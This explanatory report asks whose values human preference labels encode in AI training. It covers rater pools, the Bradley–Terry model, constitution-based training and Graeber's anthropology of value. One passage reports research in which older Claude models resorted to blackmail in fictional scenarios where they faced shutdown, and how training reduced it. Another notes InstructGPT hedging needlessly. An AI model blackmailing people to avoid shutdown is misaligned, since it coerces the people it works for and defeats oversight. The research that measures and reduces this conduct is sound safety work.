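# Whose Values Does Human Feedback Encode? Cultural Differences in Value and the Data Used to Train AI Systems

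## How human judgments train a model, and who gives them

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which one they think is better, and this record is a preference label. The company uses many thousands of these labels to adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of answer people picked. The people who supply the labels are the model's rater pool.

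Researchers often describe the trained model as aligned with "human preferences" or "human values". That description assumes that a small group's choices reveal what people in general care about, and there are reasons to doubt this. The anthropologist David Graeber (1961–2020) held that value is the importance people's actions take on within some larger social whole, and these wholes differ between societies. If he was right, a few dozen raters may be unable to represent everyone's values, however carefully they work. How much this matters depends on who the raters are and how training uses their labels.

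### From predicted text to preferred answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives high probability to the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can write fluently about nearly anything, but it has no special tendency to do what a user asks. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

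*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into a usable assistant called InstructGPT.

Raters first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI continued the model's training on about 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that this method is limited because good answers are slow and expensive to write, and because there is no single correct answer to imitate for qualities like tone or politeness. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

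For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater also ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were far more preference labels than prompts.

OpenAI then used the labels to train a reward model. To make one, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is trained to score the response the rater preferred above the one the rater rejected, until it can also score responses that no rater has seen.

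The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The fine-tuned language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. Without a constraint, the language model tends to learn responses that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The raters' judgments affect it only through the reward model's scores.

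The method worked well enough to change how the industry trains models. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### One scale for every rater

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score u, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at

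P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where e is about 2.718. Take u(a) = 2 and u(b) = 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a single score means nothing until there is another to set beside it.

During training, every label changes the gap between the two scores slightly. Suppose the scores currently imply a 73% chance that a rater will prefer a. A new label in favour of a widens the gap in proportion to the remaining 27%, the probability given to b. A label in favour of b narrows it in proportion to the 73%. These changes cancel out when 73 of every 100 labels favour a, so training moves the gap towards the value at which the implied probability matches how often raters chose each response.

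The function u takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but not the rater. A nurse in Manila and a retired teacher in Ohio may choose differently between the same two answers, yet the formula uses the same u(a) and u(b) for both of them. This reflects the single value standard, the assumption that one scale of better and worse underlies all raters' judgments, so that disagreement is error. In the Bradley–Terry model, each rater reads the same scale with some random error.

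Imagine that a user asks whether to take a job abroad while a parent is ill. Response a encourages the move, and response b advises staying. Out of 100 raters, 73 choose a. Perhaps all 100 found the choice difficult and leaned the same way, so that any of them might have answered differently on another day. Or perhaps 73 were certain that a was right and 27 were equally certain that it was wrong, because they hold different views of what a child owes a parent. The Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of one point in both cases. (What a reward model learns from raters who really do disagree has a mathematics of its own.)

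For many prompts the assumption does no harm. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that such facts can change. The rater preferred the second, which was correct. A rater from anywhere else would have had the same reason to prefer it, so a dissenting label here is probably an error. But the formula treats the dissenting label about the ill parent the same way.

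Statisticians know that raters differ. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous" and list differences between raters among the field's research problems. Modellers use a single u because it makes the arithmetic manageable, not because studies of people found one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model but still assumes a single u that does not depend on the rater. For a given u, the best possible language model under the RLHF penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for u gives τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant that cancels when one response's score is subtracted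 from another's. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on preference labels.

### The rater pools of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a firm that supplies labelled data. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, and it gave candidates a four-part test.

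Candidates flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked responses by quality. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement for each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, aiming for 6 or above. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers used this question as a substitute for hiring by demographic criteria, which OpenAI said it could not legally do.

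This kind of screening builds in the single value standard before training begins. The test treated candidates who ranked responses differently from OpenAI's researchers as worse at ranking. Screening evidently did not cause the raters' later agreement with one another, which averaged 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of raters from the same suppliers without screening them, and these raters agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time.

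The researchers also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of raters it had not been trained on. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of raters it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop is good evidence that the labels did not just reflect the quirks of 40 people, but much weaker evidence that they reflect the preferences of people in general. The left-out raters were recruited through the same suppliers and did the same job in the same language.

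Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which complicates the assumption critics sometimes make that early chatbots learned the tastes of Americans. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe contributed about one person each. Three quarters of the group were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The group included many nationalities for its size, but one Zimbabwean with good English and an Upwork account can't show much about what Zimbabweans value. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

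The raters also had to follow OpenAI's guidance rather than their own taste. OpenAI asked them to infer what the user wanted, gave them written instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Instructions like these can visibly affect how a model answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows.

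They wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They added that, to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one rater. When only one person has labelled a pair, the data don't directly show whether anyone else would have disagreed.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its raters more freedom in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Raters talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply,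 so that the researchers could train against it. However, the instructions told raters that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and that it should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour.

This pool was narrower in nationality than OpenAI's. Most of the data came from US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and the rest from Upwork. At first about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the labels, and the company later settled on a core of around 30. It chose them by judging how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not check whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. Bai and colleagues had also tried workers from other countries and found their data considerably worse, but they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came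 from carelessness, how much from unfamiliar English and how much from a different idea of a good conversation.

Of the 28 core workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, about seven in ten had a degree, and none was over 54. Among 115 workers from the wider pool, 82% were white and one was Hispanic.

When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the same comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure compares raters with researchers, while OpenAI's 73% compares raters with each other, so comparing the two tells us little about which pool was more united. Bai and colleagues also noticed that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned from the raters. This would be expected if some of the disagreement was random noise,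 which averages out over many labels. The sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was a poor one, but the result gives the single value standard some support because part of the disagreement between raters does look like error.

Other findings fit a single scale less well. Reward models that Anthropic trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of harmlessness, and vice versa. A reply that fully answers a dangerous question, for example, scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. Anthropic solved this by training on both sets of labels together, which produced a single score that performed well on each. That score also weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, and the weighting came from the mix of data, not from anything a rater stated.

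Bai and colleagues also tested whether the gap between two scores predicted people's choices at the rate given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and found that it roughly did. They concluded that users would prefer a higher-scoring model at a predictable rate, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The test could not show whether Claude's eventual users would resemble those crowdworkers, a few dozen Americans.

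### What has changed since 2022

Human preference labels are now one of several sources of guidance for models, and the people who provide them have changed. Teaching slides for survey researchers from the *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) list crowdworkers alongside doctors, lawyers and linguists, who are expensive and scarce and do the specialized tasks. Firms such as Turing and Mercor now supply human-made data. A company that hires a cardiologist to compare two answers about chest pain wants medical knowledge, and on the medical facts one good cardiologist may well stand in for another. But the two answers can also differ in how bluntly they deliver bad news, or in whether they address the patient or the family, and expertise in cardiology does not determine which approach is better.

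For some tasks, developers have replaced human raters with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a computer compares the model's answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or runs the model's program against a set of tests, and rewards the model when the result is right. Cultural differences matter least for tasks with checkable answers, so even as this method grows, developers must use other methods for contested judgments.

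One of those methods is to let an AI do the rating. The developer writes down principles and gives them to a language model together with a prompt and two responses. The model picks the response that fits the principles better, and its choice replaces a human preference label. Anthropic's set of principles is unusually long, at 20,000 words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Anthropic uses the document in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on law and AI.

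*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how a written principle becomes training data. It addresses a failure of older Claude models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, which had not prepared the model for situations where it could act on its own.

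The researchers had Claude invent cases in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a reply, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to match. Training on the rewritten replies reduced the rate of misconduct in the test scenarios to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting. They had also tried building scenarios similar to the test and keeping only the responses that scored well with the reward model from their RLHF training, but this helped little. They thought this was because the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such settings.

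Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. An AI wrote these texts too. They resemble pretraining data more than conversations, and nobody compares one response with another. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

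Written principles change the question of whose values a model learns, but they do not remove it. The constitution has two lead authors and many other contributors, including Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models, but it sets out one company's intentions for its model. An advantage of the constitution is that it is public, so a reader in Dhaka can find the sentence she objects to, which she could not do with the habits of a rater pool. However, the model that applies the principles to cases got its sense of words like "harm" and "respect" from human writing and earlier rounds of human feedback. Preference labels have not disappeared either. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and Anthropic still had a reward model for RLHF when they did the work.

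Developers mostly do not disclose who their human raters are today. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Three of the questions are directly about raters: where the company gets new human-made data, what instructions it gives the workers, and what their pay, locations and protections are. These belong to a group of twelve questions on how companies acquire data, where companies tend to score badly, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 to 41 in a year. On the questions about data, computing power and the other ingredients of a model, four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine, which include the makers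 of the best-known chatbots.

The index covered models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all of which have since had successors. None of its 100 questions covers how a company selected its raters or how often they agreed, so even a company with a perfect score could leave this out. OpenAI and Anthropic both published this information in 2022. For most of the leading models, outsiders cannot find out how many people supplied the preference labels, which countries they came from, which languages they spoke, or what they disagreed about.

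No company can put every comparison to everyone, so some narrowness in the pool of raters is unavoidable. A small pool can work well when people everywhere would choose the same response, as they presumably would if the question were who South Africa's president is. It may mislead badly when their choices would differ, as with the ill parent and the job abroad.

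## Graeber's theory of value and what it asks of preference data

A preference label shows which response a rater put first, but not why. Graeber (2005) made a similar complaint about economics in *Value*, a survey for a handbook of economic anthropology. He wrote that economists model how consumers rank their preferences but no longer ask why people want what they want. They had left that question to anthropologists, sociologists and philosophers, and he thought the anthropologists had not yet answered it well.

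### One word, three meanings

Anthropologists use the word "value" in three ways. In the plural, values are what people consider worthy or important, such as family values. In economics, value is what a house or a ton of pig-iron fetches on the market. In Ferdinand de Saussure's linguistics, a word's value is its contrast with the other words in the language. "Red" means what it does because the language also has "yellow", "brown" and "pink".

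Graeber suspected that these were versions of the same thing, and he came to think that work was the link. In *It is value that brings universes into being*, Graeber (2013) pointed out that we speak of the "value" of what people make when they sell their labour, but start to speak of "values" when they work without pay. Housework is the most common unpaid work, and "family values" are the values that politicians invoke most. Religion, art and political activism follow the same pattern. Money lets people compare and exchange different kinds of paid work. Nothing does this outside the market, so the importance of unpaid work takes separate forms that are hard to compare.

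### Kluckhohn's list and Dumont's ranks

In the 1950s the Harvard anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn tried to turn his field into a comparative study of values. According to Graeber, Kluckhohn defined values as "conceptions of the desirable", meaning ideas about what people ought to want. A man may want a third drink but think he shouldn't want it, and only the belief that he shouldn't involves a value in this sense. A rater who picks the funnier of two answers may be choosing what they want or what they think they ought to want, and the label is the same in both cases.

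Kluckhohn's test case was Rimrock, an area of New Mexico where Navaho, Zuñi, Mormon, Texan and Mexican-American communities lived side by side. Because all five shared the same environment, he thought it was as close to a controlled experiment as anthropology could get. He sent students to study each community, but they had trouble comparing their findings. The Navaho often talked about "harmony" and the Texans about "success". A student could work out what each word meant to the people who used it, but could not compare harmony and success as amounts of the same thing.

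So Kluckhohn moved to a more abstract level. He reasoned that every culture has to answer certain questions. Are human beings good or evil? Should they live in harmony with nature, master it or submit to it? Do they owe their first loyalty to themselves, to their group or to other individuals? He called the answers value orientations, and he could compare them across cultures. But his team then found it very hard to get back to particulars. They could not work out from a community's view of nature which crops its farmers preferred, or which marriages it thought incestuous, and the study was published without conclusions.

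A company that asks raters in many countries to pick the more "helpful" answer faces the same difficulty, because nearly everyone values helpfulness but people can still disagree about which of two answers is more helpful.

Louis Dumont, a French anthropologist best known for his work on caste in India, thought that values come in ranked systems and that one has to compare whole societies. He argued that in any important pair of ideas, one is superior and stands for both. When you offer your right hand to shake, for example, it represents all of you, including your left hand. Dumont also ranked areas of life. Kings outrank Brahmans in politics, where power counts, and can give them orders. But Brahmans are superior overall, because they outrank kings in religion, where purity counts, and religion is the wider sphere.

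If Dumont was right, we can't say who ranks higher until we know which sphere we are in. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it can account for the sphere when the prompt makes it clear, but not when only the rater knows whether she is judging an answer as a matter of religion or of politics.

Graeber agreed with Dumont that values make sense only within a larger whole, but he thought the idea that one term "includes" its opposite was slippery. He also preferred a theory that did not treat hierarchy as natural or inevitable, and he found one in Terence Turner's work.

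### How the Kayapo produce value

*Value as the Importance of Actions* (Graeber, 2005), a chapter from Graeber's 2001 book that was reissued with a new preface, starts from the idea that people ultimately evaluate actions, not things. In the handbook survey, Graeber defines value as the way people picture how much their own actions matter within some larger whole.

He took the idea from Karl Marx, by way of Turner. Marx measured a product's value by the share of a society's total labour that goes into it. In Graeber's example, the share of their creative energy that Americans spend on making cars measures how much cars matter to them. Workers see the importance of their work in their wages. They also go to work to earn those wages, so a wage helps bring about the activity it represents. Graeber thought every system of value has tokens like this. A diploma, for example, represents learning,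 and students learn partly to get one.

Turner wanted to know whether the same analysis would work in a society without wages. He had studied the Kayapo of central Brazil for about thirty years. A Kayapo village is a ring of houses around a plaza. Each house typically holds three generations, including the daughters' husbands, who move in once they become fathers. Most of the work of raising children into adults happens in these houses.

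A boy leaves home at about eight to live in the men's house on the plaza. "Substitute parents" from the other half of the village sponsor his entry into public life, and he moves up a grade at about fourteen. When his first child is born, he joins his wife's household as its most junior man. He must act ashamed in front of her parents and hide his appetite for food and sex, while they show theirs freely and tell him what to do. Girls pass through grades of their own, but they never move to the plaza or lead its politics.

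Turner saw two values in these relationships. One is the freedom from restraint that the wife's parents enjoy. The Kayapo have no name for it, and Turner called it dominance. The other is beauty, which for the Kayapo means completeness, perfection and finesse. Beauty is linked to easier relationships, such as those between grandparents and grandchildren. People see it above all in the great ceremonies where certain children receive "beautiful names" and heirloom jewellery.

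One cycle of family life turns a child into an adult who can marry. A second cycle turns the humble young couple into the heads of a large household, but this time their daughters and sons-in-law do the work of raising children, and the older couple gain status from that labour. Even a man with no daughters gains status, because he moves up through the system of grades with the rest of his generation.

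At the top, elders perform in public. Older women keen, senior men make speeches, and chiefs chant, in ascending order of prestige. Chanting combines the two values, because a chief expresses himself without restraint and with complete mastery of style. In Turner's analysis, the chant partly serves the purpose that a wage serves elsewhere, by giving the importance of years of labour a visible form that makes it real to people. But the chief gets the credit for work done mostly by women and younger people.

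The Kayapo say that a proper village has two halves, each with its own men's house, but no village has had both since 1936 because rivalries have always split villages. People still describe the complete village, and they improvise the two halves when a ceremony needs them. The "larger whole" in Graeber's definition can therefore exist mostly in people's imaginations.

All this rests heavily on one ethnographer's interpretation. Many of Turner's key papers were unpublished when Graeber wrote, and Graeber called his own version of them idiosyncratic. The case is good evidence that such a system of value can exist, but much weaker evidence that all societies work this way.

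### Proportion, rank and incommensurable values

Graeber argues that value always involves comparison, but that people compare in different ways. With money, they compare in exact proportions, so a house at 300,000 euros is worth ten cars at 30,000. They can only rank some other things. The Kayapo rank chanting above speeches and speeches above keening, but nobody can say how many speeches equal one chant. Beautiful names are each unique and have no rank, so people can only say whether a child has one. Values like these are incommensurable, which means that people cannot trade them off on a single scale.

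People in market societies have incommensurable values too. Graeber says nobody will ever produce a formula for how much one may neglect one's family for the sake of art, or betray one's political principles for one's religion. He grants that people make such decisions all the time, but he thinks even suggesting a formula for them would be odd and probably offensive.

An economist might reply that the decisions reveal the formula. If a painter misses her daughter's birthday for the opening of an exhibition, she has shown how much the birthday was worth to her. But this assumes that she was weighing both on one scale. Suppose that she was torn between them. If they had been exactly equal in value, a slightly higher fee from the gallery should have settled the matter, yet many people in her position would stay torn. (This isn't conclusive, because she might also be unsure how much each is worth.)

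The Bradley–Terry formula makes the economist's assumption. Ranking alone is no problem for it, since any consistent ranking of a list of responses can be written as a list of numbers. But the formula also needs distances between the numbers. Rearranged, it turns the share p of raters who choose a over b into a gap between the two scores:

u(a) − u(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 99% majority gives a gap of 4.6 points, and a 99.9% majority gives 6.9. If all raters agree, no finite gap is large enough, so the gap that the reward model ends up with depends on when training stops and other technical choices. And if raters split evenly because they can't compare the two responses at all, the gap is zero, exactly as if they had found them equally good.

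### Audiences and arenas

Graeber held that value can only be realized in other people's eyes, which is why the Kayapo chief needs listeners. For the person pursuing value, "society" is the audience whose opinion matters to them. A nineteenth-century German peasant cared what his neighbours thought of him but never considered the views of a Chinese merchant. In Graeber's view, the audience only recognizes value that people's work has already produced.

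Modern societies contain many such audiences, each with its own idea of what is worth doing. Graeber calls them arenas, and his examples include universities, fashion, sport and the art world. Each can seem like a complete universe from the inside, yet people constantly move between them without feeling any contradiction. A surgeon may care about her standing among other surgeons all week and think only about her football club on Saturday.

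For Graeber, politics is about how these arenas relate to each other. He follows Turner in saying that politics is ultimately about what counts as value, and only secondarily about who gets it. For example, members of student duelling societies in Germany around 1900 fought with blades over insults, much as gang members in Chicago later fought with knives. The students' idea of honour had the highest standing in German society, while most Americans have contempt for the gangs' idea of honour.

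A British dispute after the financial crash of 2008 also fits this account. In its plans for universities, the government assumed that students study to earn more later. Students occupied buildings in protest, and their first demand was recognition that education is a value in itself. Even if the two sides had agreed completely about which degrees lead to the highest salaries, they would still have disagreed about whether salaries were the right measure.

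When a company writes a rating criterion, it takes a position in this kind of dispute. Anthropic's instructions to its early raters called for politeness, so the raters could choose between two polite answers but couldn't decide whether politeness should count.

### Why Graeber was not a cultural relativist

Graeber's theory of value is about actions and the audiences that recognize them, and one person may have several audiences in a single day. Short summaries sometimes mistakenly say that he defines value as a culturally defined model of meaning. That would imply that each culture has its own model, and that a company could represent everyone by hiring a few raters from each.

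Graeber also thought that bounded "cultures" were a poor unit of analysis. The anthropologist Joel Robbins had described Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn as a society with one highest value, the redemption of the Jewish people, which men serve by studying the Torah. Graeber accepted the details but objected to treating the community as a closed whole. A Hasidic man might also be in an airport, in a police cell or bargaining with a camera wholesaler, each time as part of a larger arena that he did little to shape. Graeber argued that drawing a boundary around the community and calling it a society is itself a political act.

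Graeber wrote that if humans are ultimately the same sort of creature, we have to assume that at some level they are all pursuing the same sorts of thing. He gave no evidence for this and treated it as an assumption that anyone comparing societies has to make. He used the term "infravalues" for goods such as food, health and physical safety, which people need before they can pursue anything else.

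People who share a need may disagree about how important it is. Graeber points out that state-socialist governments in the twentieth century used the need for food, shelter and health care to justify suppressing religious and political freedom. Someone can want food and shelter as much as those governments did and still think they were wrong to suppress those freedoms.

Graeber's views on relativism are clearest in an argument about a hail charm. Farmers in part of Madagascar use charms to protect their crops, and Graeber had written that one charm, Ravololona, could not really stop hail. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro objected that Graeber was explaining away local ideas about magic with a Western theory that local people would probably not accept. Graeber (2015), in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”*, replied that people in Betafo, where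 he had done his fieldwork, said such things all the time. Many called Ravololona a fraud. Most of these thought some other charm probably worked, and a few thought none did. Arguing about which charms worked was a popular pastime, so there was no single local belief for Graeber to contradict.

Graeber described himself as "an ontological realist and theoretical relativist". In other words, there is one real world, but no theory can describe it completely, so it is good to have many theories, even incompatible ones. It also follows that a claim can be false no matter who makes it.

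Graeber accepted relativism as a method, in which the anthropologist tries to understand people in their own terms, but objected to it as a political principle that nobody may judge what people in another culture do. To apply that principle, someone has to decide where one culture ends and another begins, such as whether the Nuer of South Sudan and the neighbouring Dinka are close enough to belong to one moral community and so may judge each other. Someone also has to decide who speaks for the Nuer, whose elders and prophets may disagree. Nuer ideas about authority can't settle this, because we would already need to know whose ideas count as Nuer. Graeber concluded that authority is the one thing a cultural relativist can't be relativistic about.

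A company that recruits ten raters from each country runs into the same problem. It uses national borders to define the groups and a hiring process to decide who speaks for each one. The extra raters may well notice things others miss, but ten Kenyans with good English and a laptop are not a sample of "Kenyan values."

Graeber accepted a good deal of descriptive relativity but not normative relativism. He thought values need some basis in reality, because otherwise there would be no solid reason to think a diversity of views is good. He was drawn to the philosopher Roy Bhaskar's argument that anyone who sorts facts from falsehoods already values truth.

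### Objections to the theory

*No Outside?*, a chapter of the book *Value and Worthlessness*, calls Graeber's theory "emic, particularistic, and idealist" ("emic" means described from the participants' point of view). It says he returned to an old-fashioned idea of bounded cultures and left out capital and labour. The chapter argues that value under capitalism operates independently of what people think. Competition forces firms to raise productivity and hold down wages whether or not anybody thinks this is important, so a theory that starts with what people find important will miss it.

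The criticism that Graeber treats cultures as bounded applies somewhat to his examples, many of which are villages, but much less to his argument, since he criticized Robbins for the same thing. The complaint that labour "basically has no mention" in the theory is hard to reconcile with the chapter on the Kayapo, which is largely about who does the work and who gets the credit.

The objection about capital is stronger. Graeber's theory explains little of what competition makes people do against their own judgment. This matters for preference labels because raters are paid workers. If a rater gets more work by being quick and agreeing with the client, her labels may reflect those pressures more than what she considers important.

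Another objection comes from Marilyn Strathern, who studied the Melpa of Papua New Guinea. Melpa women do most of the work of raising pigs, and men win fame by giving the pigs away in ceremonies. Another anthropologist, Josephides, had argued that these ceremonies hide the women's labour. As Graeber reports it, Strathern replied that to call this exploitation assumes that people have a right to what they produce, which is not a Melpa idea. Graeber answered that the women's daily work produces pigs but also maintains the division between the home and the public stage that shuts them out. He seems right that one can describe this without a theory of property. But "exploitation" is still a moral judgment, and Graeber was willing to make it whether or not Melpa women would agree.

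The theory is also hard to test. If two groups seem to want quite different things, Graeber can always say that they want the same sort of thing at some deeper level, and he gives no method for finding that level. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about preference data than for predicting the answers.

### Four conditions for a narrow rater pool

Graeber did not write about AI training data in any of these texts. The four conditions below are this report's inferences from his theory, and he might not have accepted them. A comparison between two responses must meet these conditions before a small group's labels can stand in for the judgments of a wider population. The conditions apply to each comparison separately, so the same raters may represent that population well on one question and poorly on the next.

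The most obvious requirement is that the wider population would rank the responses the same way. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that has been on the counter since yesterday. One response says to throw it away, and the other wrongly says reheating will make it safe. Health is one of Graeber's infravalues, and almost anyone who knew the facts would prefer the first response.

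Suppose a user asks how much to spend on her father's funeral. One response recommends a simple burial so she can save for her children's education. The other recommends borrowing money for a funeral that the whole village can attend. Some raters will see the funeral mainly as an expense, while others will see it as the occasion when people publicly recognize what her father did with his life. If the pool contains only the first kind of rater, collecting more labels from it will make the result look more certain without making it more representative.

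People also have to understand the criterion in the same way, which is where Kluckhohn's project ran into trouble. Raters anywhere can check whether an answer stays within a user's fifty-word limit, but they may disagree about what makes a reply to an elderly customer respectful. One rater may think respect means formal titles and tactful, indirect language, while another thinks it means admitting a mistake plainly and talking to the customer as an equal. Both might rank respect above every other quality and still choose different replies.

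Conversely, two raters may choose the same reply for different reasons, one because it uses the customer's title and the other because it admits the mistake. Their labels agree, but they would disagree about a reply that did only one of these things. This is a serious problem for a reward model, which is used to score responses that nobody has rated.

When a response is better in one way and worse in another, the goods must also share one scale. Someone looking for a flight may have to choose between saving 40 euros and arriving an hour earlier. Travellers disagree about how much an hour is worth, but most would pay something for it, so an average makes sense.

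Scoring responses on a single scale makes much less sense when a user asks whether to sell her grandmother's wedding necklace to pay off a credit card. One response explains how to get a good price. The other says that a necklace like that isn't for selling and suggests other ways to deal with the debt. A rater who prefers the second response is saying that money is the wrong way to think about the necklace, not that it is worth a lot of money. The reward model still puts both responses on one scale, where the first could score higher if its advice about jewellers were good enough. A bigger rater pool wouldn't fix this, even if it included everyone in the world, because the scale comes from the reward model's formula.

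Finally, raters have to judge from their own standpoint. A rater might, for example, read two messages of condolence and pick the one she would rather receive after a death in her own family. If nobody checks her choice against a correct answer, her label is some evidence of what she values, and perhaps of what people like her value.

Now imagine she finds one message much too chatty for a bereavement, but picks it anyway because her instructions say a good assistant is warm and friendly. In Graeber's terms, her audience is now the company. The label shows that she understood the instructions. If all the raters did the same, their labels would agree closely even if the raters came from forty countries, and the company might easily mistake this agreement for a universal human preference.

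A rater's own standpoint isn't always obvious. The same woman may judge a message differently as a daughter, as a member of her church and as someone doing a paid job. Which standpoint matters depends on the question, and for a message of condolence it is probably not that of a paid worker. For the question about the rice, her standpoint makes little difference, because she can give the right answer whether she is doing it for the money or for another reason.

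## Surveys and experiments on what cultures value in common and where they differ

Graeber assumed, without giving evidence, that people everywhere pursue the same sorts of things at some level. Other researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on the question. Some conclude that moral values are close to universal, and others that they vary fundamentally. Both groups can be right, because they asked different kinds of questions.

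People can agree or disagree about values at three levels: whether something is good at all, how it ranks when it conflicts with another good, and which acts count as instances of it. Two managers may both think it is good to help one's family, but one may think family matters more than treating job applicants equally, while the other thinks it matters less. Even if both put family first, they may disagree about whether paying off a cousin's gambling debts really helps him.

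Kluckhohn's team could compare communities in the abstract but got stuck when they returned to specifics such as crops and marriages. If their experience is typical, people from different cultures should agree most about what is good in general, and less as the questions become more specific. That would matter for preference labels, because raters almost always judge whether one particular message is better than another rather than general questions such as whether kindness is good.

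### Whether something counts as good

John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral rule is rejected by some society. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) ran the broadest test of this idea in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predict that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

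The researchers searched a large archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics in 60 societies from every part of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs, and 761 of these showed whether people approved of at least one of the seven behaviours. Some paragraphs covered several behaviours, so there were 962 observations. People approved of the behaviour in 961 of them. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

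The researchers found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping relatives in 47, of bravery in 32 and of fair division in only nine. These gaps probably reflect the archive more than the societies. The ethnographers had not set out to record these seven values, and the more they had written about a society, the more of the seven the researchers found. The researchers also defined fairness narrowly, counting sharing only when it settled or prevented a dispute and excluding general praise for generosity.

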